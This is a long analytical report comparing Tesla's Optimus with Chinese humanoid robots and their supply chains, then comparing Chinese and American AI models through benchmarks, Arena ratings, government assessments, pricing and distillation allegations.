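The useful numbers for judging a humanoid robot are its output compared with a person's, the hours it runs between failures, and how often it succeeds with unfamiliar objects and tasks. Tesla has published none of these for Optimus, and no outsider has verified its factory work, according to New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026). In October Musk promised that within a month or two he would show Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed it for. A demonstration like that would be interesting,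 but it wouldn't show how often the robot succeeds, because a company can film twenty attempts and release one.

Some competitors have released more data. Figure, a Californian start-up, ran robots for over 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they helped build 30,000 cars. Figure says the robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts, or about 72 an hour, and placed over 99 percent of them correctly. The forearm failed more often than any other part of the robot. Figure chose which results to publish. The robots loaded the same few parts in the same place, so the results don't show how they would handle a new task.

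UBTech's Walker S2 is one of the leading Chinese factory robots. The company's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that it was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only at certain jobs, such as stacking boxes. It can still make sense for a buyer if it is cheap enough and works two shifts.

The best public tests of Chinese humanoids measure walking and running. According to IDC, more than 100 teams entered Beijing's 2026 half-marathon for humanoids, 38 percent of them used fully autonomous navigation, and some robots ran faster than people. No comparable contest tests Optimus against Chinese robots on tasks done with the hands. Rocking Robots reported that Omdia rated makers in eight categories and gave AgiBot its top grade in six, more than any other company, but placed Tesla in the same first tier as AgiBot and Unitree. These ratings are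 analysts' opinions, but they don't support the idea that Tesla is clearly ahead.

Musk's claim to lead in intelligence, dexterity and hand design remains a forecast about a robot whose performance Tesla does not disclose. He may be right. Tesla has reason to hide a good design, and Electrek reports that it delayed unveiling its third-generation robot partly because competitors study its videos frame by frame. But Tesla could also be hiding a weak design, and outsiders can't tell which is true.

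### The makers Musk leaves out

Musk says he knows of no serious competitor outside China, which dismisses several companies that have done more factory or warehouse work than Tesla, including Figure and Agility Robotics. Agility's Digit robots had moved over 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia by November 2025. In Musk's favour, neither firm makes many robots. If Chinese makers shipped 95 to 97 percent of the 22,000 humanoids that Counterpoint counted in the first half of 2026, all other makers together shipped about 700 to 1,100, no more than Galbot alone.

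Boston Dynamics is harder to dismiss. The South Korean carmaker Hyundai owns most of the American company and knows as much as anyone about mass-producing complicated machines. Hyundai and its sister brand Kia sell about 7 million vehicles a year, more than four times as many as Tesla. In January 2026 Hyundai announced plans for an American factory able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028, and for Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid to start work at Hyundai's car plant in Georgia in 2028. That capacity is far below Tesla's target of a million, but it is more than AgiBot was making in the first half of 2026.

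Hyundai's factory is only a plan, but so are Tesla's million robots. If Musk excludes Hyundai from his list of competitors with the capacity for mass production for that reason, he has to exclude Tesla too. His claim does hold in a narrower form, because every company so far counted as making humanoids in the thousands is Chinese.

### Bubble warnings and thin demand

In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, warned of the risk of a bubble in humanoid robots. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said that China had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries, and that the country had to stop near-identical products from flooding the market and crowding out research. The warning came from a government that supports the industry in its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Funding has since cooled,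 according to Modern Robotics.

If a bubble in humanoid robots burst, it would hurt many Chinese companies but wouldn't necessarily make China a weaker competitor. Chinese carmaking went through a severe shakeout, and BYD emerged stronger. The robot market is already concentrated, and Unitree, at least, is profitable, so it might survive a fall in investment that bankrupted a hundred smaller firms. The comparison with carmaking fails if there is little demand for humanoids at any price, because the surviving firms would then have almost no market to compete for.

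That possibility threatens Tesla more than anyone because it plans to build so many robots. IDC expects worldwide sales of about 510,000 humanoids in 2030, roughly half of what the Fremont line alone should eventually make in a year. Omdia is more optimistic and forecasts 2.6 million for 2035. Tesla could guarantee some early demand by using robots in its own factories first, but it employs well under 200,000 people, so one year at full output would give it several robots for every worker.

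Forecasts have been too low as well as too high. Counterpoint expected makers to ship just over 50,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026, and they had already shipped 38,000 by the end of September. Over 80 percent of the users IDC surveyed planned to deploy robots for jobs such as moving boxes and loading machines within three years, although those plans may not lead to orders. IDC also found much more interest in renting, which makes it cheaper for a factory to try a humanoid and easier to send it back. If factories still don't want many humanoids in 2028, AgiBot and Unitree can keep selling to theme parks and universities, but Tesla is building its production lines for industrial customers it doesn't have yet.

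## Robot parts and magnets: a rival that is also a supplier

Most of the suppliers and critical materials for Optimus are in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's robotics ambitions rest on the knife edge of US-China trade relations*. The manufacturing scale that Musk praised in January therefore helps Tesla as well as its competitors. Relying on these suppliers and materials also gives the Chinese government a way to slow Tesla down, as happened in April 2025, when a new export rule for magnets disrupted work on the robot.

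### Inside a robot's joint

The parts of a humanoid robot typically cost between $30,000 and $150,000, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Actuators make up 40 to 60 percent of that. Sensors account for 10 to 20 percent, computers for 10 to 15, and the frame and the battery for 5 to 10 each. Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its newest hands, so making it cheaply depends mostly on the cost of actuators.

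The actuator in a robot's shoulder or elbow has an electric motor, in which current in copper coils pushes against permanent magnets. The motor drives a reducer, usually a harmonic one, in which a thin, flexible toothed ring sits inside a rigid one. If the flexible ring has 200 teeth and the rigid one 202, each turn of the motor shifts one ring against the other by only two teeth, so the joint turns once for every 100 turns of the motor, with nearly 100 times the turning force. The thin ring bends on every turn of the motor, so small errors in its shape or steel soon wear it out.

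A robot's legs often need a straight push instead of a rotation. To produce it, the motor turns a planetary roller screw, in which threaded rollers sit between a central screw and a nut. The rollers spread the load over many points of contact, so a slim screw can carry the robot's weight. Few companies can grind these threads accurately enough.

The table shows who makes the main parts. The figures for assembled actuators and harmonic reducers come from Humanoid.guide (2026), an industry site. The ball screw figure comes from *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. The other percentages come from McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* and are shares of production capacity.

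| Part | Leading makers outside China | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled actuators | Tesla and other robot makers, for their own use | 55% |
| Harmonic reducers | Harmonic Drive Systems (Japan), 50% | 42% |
| Planetary roller screws | SKF (Sweden) and a few others | no sound figure |
| High-precision ball screws | Schaeffler (Germany), THK and NSK (Japan), together 90% | at most 10% |
| Motors | many makers for cars and factories | no sound figure |
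| Magnets inside the motors | Japan and the US, 3% each | 90% |
| Precision bearings | Japan 25%, Germany 20% | 40% |
| Position sensors | Japan 30%, Germany 15% | 40% |
| Motor control electronics | Japan 20%, South Korea 15% | 30% |
| Force sensors | ATI (US), OnRobot (Denmark) | no sound figure |
| Battery cells | LG and Samsung (South Korea), Panasonic (Japan) | no sound figure |
| Hands | robot makers, mostly to their own designs | no sound figure |

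China dominates the supply of magnets but not of other robot parts. It is strong in parts that its electric-car industry already uses in large numbers, and weaker in the most precise mechanical ones. A Chinese ranking cited by MERICS gives Japan an A for key components, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C.

Chinese firms are catching up in reducers, where Humanoid.guide puts their cost advantage at 30 to 70 percent. The Body Problem, a robotics newsletter, reports that the Chinese company Leaderdrive has roughly tripled its share of China's harmonic reducer market since 2018.

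The press often cites a less useful figure for China's share, 63 percent. CIW's *China Holds 63% of Global Humanoid Robot Supply Chain* takes it from a Morgan Stanley report, but MERICS describes it as a share of the key companies. A count of companies gives a small gear workshop the same weight as a large magnet producer. CIW also puts China's share of body parts at 45 percent and calls this China's most dominant segment, which cannot be right if the overall share is 63 percent.

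### What Chinese parts save

Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 how much a humanoid robot's parts would cost with and without Chinese suppliers. RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) reports the estimate as roughly $46,000 with them and $131,000 without them for Optimus Gen 2, an earlier version of the robot. *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026) quotes almost the same figures from Morgan Stanley, but for "a humanoid robot" in general.

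Both figures cover parts but not assembly, engineering or software, and they are a bank's estimates, not Tesla's accounts. Another Morgan Stanley breakdown put the parts of the same Optimus at $55,000, according to Live in the Future's *Tesla Needs 43 Optimus Robots to Match One Model S Battery*.

Tesla could bear the difference of $85,000 per robot for a few hundred prototypes. For the million robots a year that it eventually wants to build at Fremont, the difference would come to $85 billion, nearly as much as Tesla's revenue in 2025. The real difference would be smaller, because suppliers outside China would also charge less per part at that volume. But they would first have to build the factories, and they have little reason to until someone places a large order.

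The gap is similar for a simpler machine, the robot arm. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimated that the same arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China, and found that even parts labelled American-made rely heavily on foreign inputs.

The most recent estimate covers only the supply chain Tesla uses. Counterpoint Research's *Tesla to Leverage EV Experience and Chinese Partners to Ace Humanoids Market* puts the cost of making the third-generation Optimus at more than $60,000 in the second half of 2026, and the hands at nearly 20 percent of the parts cost. The robot has a new, more complicated hand, and Counterpoint's total covers manufacturing, not just parts, so the figure doesn't mean that Chinese parts have become more expensive.

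Tesla's cost per robot would have to fall by two thirds to reach $20,000, which McKinsey says is a widely cited long-term target in the industry. In Luna Sun's *Tesla can’t make Optimus robot for US$20,000 without China, humanoid experts say*, Chinese industry insiders said Tesla could not reach that target without Chinese suppliers. The insiders had an interest in saying so, but the cost estimates support their claim.

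Customers will care about these costs too. MERICS cites a calculation by the Chinese broker Guotai Securities, which assumed that a worker costs a factory 80,000 yuan a year and that the factory wants to recoup the price of a robot within two years. A robot that fully replaces the worker can cost at most 160,000 yuan, or about $24,000, and one that works half as fast can cost at most half that. Higher American wages would justify a higher price, but hardly one high enough to cover $131,000 of parts.

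### The magnet episode

The strongest permanent magnets consist mainly of iron, boron and neodymium, one of the 17 metals known as rare earths. Many also contain a little dysprosium or terbium, scarcer rare earths that help a magnet keep its strength when hot. Heat resistance matters in a robot because its motors work hard in small, closed spaces.

In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. The rule also covered magnets containing two of them, dysprosium and terbium. On Tesla's 22 April earnings call, Musk said that "Optimus was affected by the magnet issue from China" and that he hoped to get a licence, according to Lim's *Elon Musk worries Chinese companies will fill out the world’s top 10* (2025). In May, China shipped only 46.4 tonnes of rare-earth magnets to the United States, according to MiningMX's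 *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026).

The magnet shortage probably explains only a small part of Optimus's delays. MiningMX reports that magnet shipments to the United States in August 2026 were 512 tonnes, 13 percent less than a year earlier, which implies about 590 tonnes in August 2025. American buyers as a group were getting magnets again within months, yet Tesla finished 2025 with at most a tenth of the robots it had planned. Customs totals don't show whether Tesla had its own licence by then, but the trouble with Optimus's hand had nothing to do with export rules.

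China went much further in October 2025, adding five more rare earths to the list and extending its controls to goods made abroad with even traces of Chinese material, as Baskaran (2025) explained in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*. A few weeks later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and China suspended the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, the Chinese commerce ministry extended it to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

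The truce left in place the rule that affected Optimus. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that exporters still need a licence for each sale of the seven rare earths that China listed in April 2025. If the suspension ends in January, Tesla will also face the October rules.

China now approves enough export licences to keep foreign factories running, and it can speed up or slow down approvals. Hsiao (2026) reported in *China's magnet exports hit record highs* that China's worldwide magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, even as it held back shipments to the United States and placed new restrictions on Japan. Shipments to the United States were 20 percent lower in August than in July. The research firm Capital Economics blamed the drop on slower licence approvals and told the Financial Times that China seemed willing to test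 the limits of the truce.

Beijing also uses the licences to bargain. In October 2026 a ministry spokesman said China would keep facilitating licences for Europe and hoped Europe would do the same for Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026).

### How a cheap part stops a production line

A part's price is a poor guide to how much damage its absence can do. Live in the Future puts the battery in Optimus Gen 2 at about $300, or half a percent of the total cost of the robot's parts. The robot is useless without a battery, but Tesla could buy cells from several large manufacturers in China, South Korea and Japan, so no single supplier can hold up production for long.

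Magnets are harder to replace. They sit inside the motors in the robot's joints, so Tesla can't build the rest of the robot and add them at the end. It could switch to weaker magnets that need no rare earths, but the motors would have to be larger to produce the same force. Larger motors would make the arms heavier and put more strain on every joint that lifts them, so engineers would have to redesign the actuators and test their durability again.

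Tesla eventually aims to build 20,000 robots a week, which would require about 1.6 million actuators. If its magnet supplier delivered only 90 percent of the order, Tesla could finish at most 90 percent of the robots once its stock ran out, and the lost output would be worth far more than the missing magnets.

Tesla could easily stockpile enough magnets for its current output, but its exposure to Chinese supply will grow with production. If each robot contains three kilograms of magnets, a thousand robots would need three tonnes, which would fit in a single truck. A million robots a year would need 3,000 tonnes, about half of what China would send to the whole United States in a year at the August 2026 rate.

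### What China needs from abroad

Chinese robot makers depend on foreign suppliers too, mainly for computing. Most of the major ones use products from the American chip company Nvidia, according to MERICS. AgiBot, Unitree, UBTech and Galbot were among the first companies to receive Jetson Thor, a small Nvidia computer that runs AI models inside a robot. Unitree also trains its robots' movements in Nvidia's simulation software. American export controls have focused on the larger chips used in data centres, but MERICS warns that they could extend to robot chips as those become more powerful.

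In February 2025 Sunny Cheung, a researcher at the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, told a US congressional commission that China also relied on foreign torque sensors, which measure the twisting force in a joint (*Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). China imports much of the machinery for making precision parts too. *The Body Problem* reports that two Japanese companies and one German one control 69 percent of China's market for computer-controlled machine tools. If Japan and Germany stopped selling these tools, existing Chinese factories could keep working but would find it harder to expand.

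A dysprosium cutoff would hurt one side sooner than a ban on Nvidia computers would hurt the other. A magnet maker would run out of dysprosium within weeks or months, whereas a robot that already has its Nvidia computer would keep working after a ban. Its maker would have to switch to a Chinese chip and rewrite software, which is slow and expensive but possible. SemiAnalysis found in 2025 that Unitree's small G1 humanoid already contained no American components. But the G1 mostly serves researchers and performers, and a robot that handles unfamiliar factory tasks may need much more computing power than Chinese suppliers can offer.

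The United States has also begun to act against finished Chinese robots. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026) reports that the Defense Department added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, and that in July the American communications regulator announced plans to restrict imports of new foreign-made humanoids. Such restrictions could protect Tesla's sales at home, as tariffs have done for its cars, but they would not make the parts for its robots cheaper or easier to get.

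### Attempts to do without China

Some American robot makers are bringing production in-house, though those that make their own motors still need outside suppliers for the magnets. According to Humanoid.guide's *US humanoid supply chain push tests China dependence*, 1X designs and makes critical parts, including motors, for its NEO humanoid in Hayward, California, and Figure is moving more of the work into its own factories.

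The American government is trying to create that supply. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in the rare-earth company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. MP planned to open a second American magnet plant in 2028. Chinese producers can cut their prices and bankrupt a new competitor before it recovers its costs. The guarantee addresses this risk, which has discouraged private investors. According to MiningMX, analysts still expect Western alternatives to take years.

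Other parts have a similar problem with investment. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains in *Physical AI* that slim profit margins deter start-ups from competing with established suppliers, and that each robot company wants different parts, so nobody can make one standard actuator for all of them.

This lack of standard parts makes China's lead somewhat smaller than it appears in the table. 凤凰网 reported that most Optimus parts are new designs. Chinese factories therefore can't simply ship them, and Tesla has a chance to make some of them in America from the start. Tesla already designs its own motors, gearboxes and computers.

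But the suppliers best placed to learn to make the new parts often make something similar already, and many of them are Chinese. Counterpoint reports that Tesla's main Optimus suppliers are expanding in China and abroad to prepare for 20,000 robots a week. Unless Tesla's contracts prevent it, what they learn from its designs will also make them better suppliers to other customers. McKinsey describes one large car-parts company that agreed within five months to work on actuators for a German robot maker, a British one and China's Leju. If Tesla teaches its suppliers to make a good robot hand cheaply, its Chinese rivals AgiBot and Unitree may buy hands from them too.

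## Chinese and American AI models compared

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available AI models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which are some months behind. If Musk's August post was about countries, the claim that China is America's biggest rival is easy to defend, because no third country comes close to China. The stronger claim, that China could take the lead, looked more plausible in July than it does now.

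The size of the American lead depends on how it is measured. Analysts compare scores on tests or in popularity votes, count how many months Chinese models take to match American ones, or look at which models customers and developers use. In spring 2026, the scores suggested that the two countries were almost level, while the time taken to catch up put China eight months behind.

### A clear second place

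Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes yearly statistics on AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 59 notable American models from 2025, 35 Chinese ones and eight from South Korea. No other country in its chart had more than one. Some press reports instead give 50 American and 30 Chinese models. Those numbers come from an earlier version of a chapter of the report, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), which used a February copy of a database that has since grown.

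A count like this is a weak measure of quality. Researchers choose the database's models by hand, looking for record results, historical importance or many citations, and each model counts equally. Alibaba had 11 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic had seven, yet Anthropic had the top-rated model in March 2026.

The gap in private investment is much larger. In 2025, investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States and $12.4 billion into AI in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Stanford HAI warns that the Chinese figure probably understates the country's spending because it leaves out guidance funds, which the Chinese government uses to invest in industries it wants to build up. But even if the true figure were five times as high, the American total would still be more than four times as large. China leads on other measures, including the number of research papers and citations.

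### What a gap of 2.7 percent means

The best-known number in the index is America's 2.7 percent lead in March 2026, from which Stanford concludes that the gap has "effectively closed". It comes from Arena, a website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview from TikTok's creator ByteDance, at 1,464. Alibaba's best model had 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424.

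On a chess-style scale, a model that leads by *d* points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes. With a 39-point lead, Claude should win about 56 percent of comparisons between the two models.

The percentage means very little, because the ratings have no natural zero. Arena could subtract 1,000 points from every model's rating without changing any of its predictions, and the same 39-point gap would then be more than 8 percent.

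Users also vote for what they can judge quickly. Most can tell which of two emails reads better, but few can tell whether a long proof is correct. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high rank on Arena may partly reflect how well a developer has adapted its model to the site.

The ratings support the modest version of Musk's claim. The best model from the French developer Mistral had 1,416 points, so China's best model was closer to America's than to Mistral's.

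*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, found an average gap of 10 to 15 percent over the year before May 2026, which includes the month for which Stanford reported 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence then found a gap of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record. The three sources' percentages are based on different scores and can't be compared directly, so on their own they don't establish whether China was gaining between March and October.

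### Counting in months

Measuring the gap in months avoids the problem of scale, because it requires knowing only when the best American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released just over six months earlier, on 11 December 2025. In hacking tests, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

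CAISI uses a method from the design of school exams to decide which models are "similar". It treats each model as a student and each task as a question, then estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. A model's chance of success on a task is 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))), so it has an even chance when the task's difficulty equals its ability and a better chance when the task is easier. This method lets CAISI place all the models on one scale even if some have no results for some of the tests.

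CAISI's results look very different from Arena's. In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times better odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means its odds are about 14 times better. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

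CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro appeared to match American models only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of them aren't public, so developers had little opportunity to train their models on those.

The table shows success rates in percent from CAISI's two reports.

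| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School contest mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another computer language (PortBench) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
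| Turning a software flaw into an attack (ExploitBench) | no figure | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Every model scores near the maximum in the first two rows, so those tests can hardly separate them and are weak evidence that China has caught up. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, the Chinese models score little more than half as much as the American ones. Part of the gap could come from Chinese developers tuning their models to well-known public tests. But GLM-5.2 falls just as far behind on ExploitBench, which is public, so the difficulty of the tasks probably matters more than their secrecy.

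Even when the scores are agreed, China's lag in months can be measured in different ways. A Chinese model usually scores between two American ones. If a Chinese model from June beats an American model from the previous October but loses to one from January, its lag could be eight months or five. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. This method depends less on the dates of individual releases, but it can miss a sudden change of pace.

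Epoch AI, the research group whose database Stanford used, has the longest record. It combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Through about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI instead compared open-weight models with closed ones and found that the open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index.

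An 8-point gap is larger than a four-month lag would usually produce. The frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. The gap is probably larger because the leading models improved faster than usual in early 2026. When leaders speed up, a follower can stay four months behind and still fall further behind in points, so the gap can narrow in months while widening in scores.

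### From July to December

On 16 July, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The next day, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought K3 had cut the American lead from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

K3 also became the first Chinese model to lead a ranking of website coding in which people vote on the results. The Decoder reported scores of 1,679 for K3, 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By the Elo formula used in chess, K3 should win about 57 percent of its comparisons with Claude.

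The same article reported that K3 solved about 39 percent of the problems on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set written by expert mathematicians, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90 percent. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

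So K3 was the best model in the world at one popular task and far behind at two harder ones. Which result matters more depends on what the model is used for, so in July a web designer had good reason to switch to K3 but a mathematician didn't.

Open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were nonetheless gaining on closed ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models for hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that independent tests placed it level with the best open-weight model and a few points behind the leading closed ones.

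The gap between the best American and Chinese models widened in the autumn. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into an "intelligence index". On 8 December, the ten highest-ranked models on the index all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47. In January the gap had been 4 points.

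Part of that jump from 4 to 18 points comes from changes to the test. Artificial Analysis has revised its index, giving non-public questions a weight of 60 percent and complicated multi-step tasks a weight of 55 percent (a question can be both). Judging by the CAISI results, both changes favour American models. The last month or so offers a better comparison. In that time the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, widening the gap from 12 points to 18. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

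Timing exaggerates swings like these. The gap shrinks when a strong Chinese model appears and grows again with each American release, so a measurement taken just after a launch favors the side that launched. The July measurement favored China, and the December one probably favors the United States because several American models had just come out in quick succession. Most of the year's overall estimates still put the gap between three and nine months, and none of the broad indexes had a Chinese model in first place.

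### Why a cheaper model can win customers

A model can be months behind the leader and still take business from it, because much of the work that companies give to AI is fairly easy. Suppose a company receives a million customer questions a month. The best model resolves 92 percent of them at five cents each, and an open-weight model resolves 90 percent at one cent each. The better model costs $40,000 more and resolves 20,000 more questions, or $2 for each extra one. If an employee can handle an unresolved question for less than $2, the cheaper model is the better choice. The better model is worth the higher price for a bank that wants to find security holes in its software, because a single missed hole could cost millions.

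Some well-known American companies use Chinese models, including Airbnb, which moved its customer-service AI to Alibaba's Qwen, and Pinterest, which uses them in its recommendations, according to eWeek's *China’s ‘AI Tigers’ Pounce*. The article also cites an estimate that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was more than four times cheaper to run than OpenAI's leading models. When the later K3 appeared, Gordon (2026) noted in Fortune that businesses around the world were increasingly questioning what they paid for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

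But most such comparisons set a mid-range Chinese model against the most expensive American ones. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, and found a modest cost advantage for DeepSeek. Its model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

By December some Chinese models had lost their cost advantage over American ones. Huxiu reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 points on the Artificial Analysis index at an average cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points at $1.01. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it writes long chains of reasoning before it answers.

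Openness may therefore be a more lasting advantage than price. A company that downloads a model can run it on its own servers, keep its customers' data there and retrain the model for its own purposes. The developer can't withdraw the model or charge more for it. Any cloud business with enough chips can usually offer it too, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing. In July, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026), no Western open-weight model was as capable as K3 or GLM-5.2, so customers who wanted a top open model had to choose a Chinese one.

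Only the download of K3 is free. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Storing them at one byte each takes 2.8 terabytes, about the combined memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips, and running the model takes more. Few companies own that much hardware, and most would rent it or pay a hosting business. Moonshot's licence also sets terms for large businesses that host K3 for others, according to TechInformed.

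Nobody has a good overall measure of use. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January, but one download may serve many people or none. Open-weight developers do worse on revenue, which is a stricter test. Z.ai took in only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, although investors valued the company at $65 billion by July 2026.

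The number of Chinese developers adds to the pressure on prices. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with dozens of Chinese companies, each able to change the economics of AI. If one falls behind, another can release the next cheap model. This argument is good on competition but weaker on leadership, because the companies must share China's limited supply of AI chips.

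A decent open-weight model limits what American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can charge for routine work, even when their customers stay, because those customers can threaten to switch. The companies can still charge high prices for tasks that only the best models can do, so their profits depend on staying ahead. A Chinese model can make that lead less valuable even if it never reaches first place.

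### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, often a stronger one. Developers commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. The dispute is over allegations that Chinese companies distilled American models without permission and against the terms of use.

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of similar conduct in a memo to the US Congress the same month. Axios repeated Anthropic's accusation in July and suggested that K3 might reflect the power of American technology.

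As evidence, Anthropic published counts of the exchanges for each company and described how it had traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and information from other companies. It didn't publish the exchanges or the account records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. China's embassy in Washington has called the accusations groundless and an attack on the progress of China's AI industry.

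Even if Anthropic's numbers are right, they don't show how much the Chinese models gained. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens. Leading models train on tens of trillions, so this would be about a thousandth of the total. But a few billion tokens from Claude could help a great deal after the initial training on ordinary text, when developers use much smaller sets of good examples to teach a model to reason, write code and use software tools.

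Distillation is much better suited to catching up than to overtaking. Some delay is unavoidable, because the student's developer can't start until the teacher is available, and then needs time to collect its answers and train the student on them. The developer can also collect only what the teacher's public version will write. The Decoder offered this as a possible reason for K3's weak hacking results, since American companies block many hacking requests. It can't be the whole explanation, because those companies don't block mathematics, and K3 was far behind there too.

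To surpass the model it learned from, a model needs another way to improve, such as practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. Chinese developers have done original work of this kind. Stanford HAI describes GRPO, a method used in DeepSeek-R1, in which the model writes several answers to the same problem and learns from how they compare under fixed rules. DeepSeek published the method, so American companies could learn from it too.

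If distillation explains much of China's progress, American companies could widen the gap by detecting and blocking the accounts used for it. American companies were cracking down on distillation in the autumn, and Chinese models did fall behind. But Chinese developers were also short of chips, and American companies released several strong models, so it's impossible to say how much the crackdown contributed. Customers get a cheap and capable model whether or not its developer copied part of it, so the allegations do less to weaken the case that China is a competitor than the case that it could lead.

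### What Chinese developers think, and what nobody can test

Chinese developers tend to describe their models more modestly than headlines do. When Moonshot announced K3, it acknowledged that people would still find the model clearly worse to use than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. In its technical report on V4 Pro, DeepSeek estimated that the model trailed the frontier by about three to six months. That gap is smaller than CAISI's figure of eight months but larger than the benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied.

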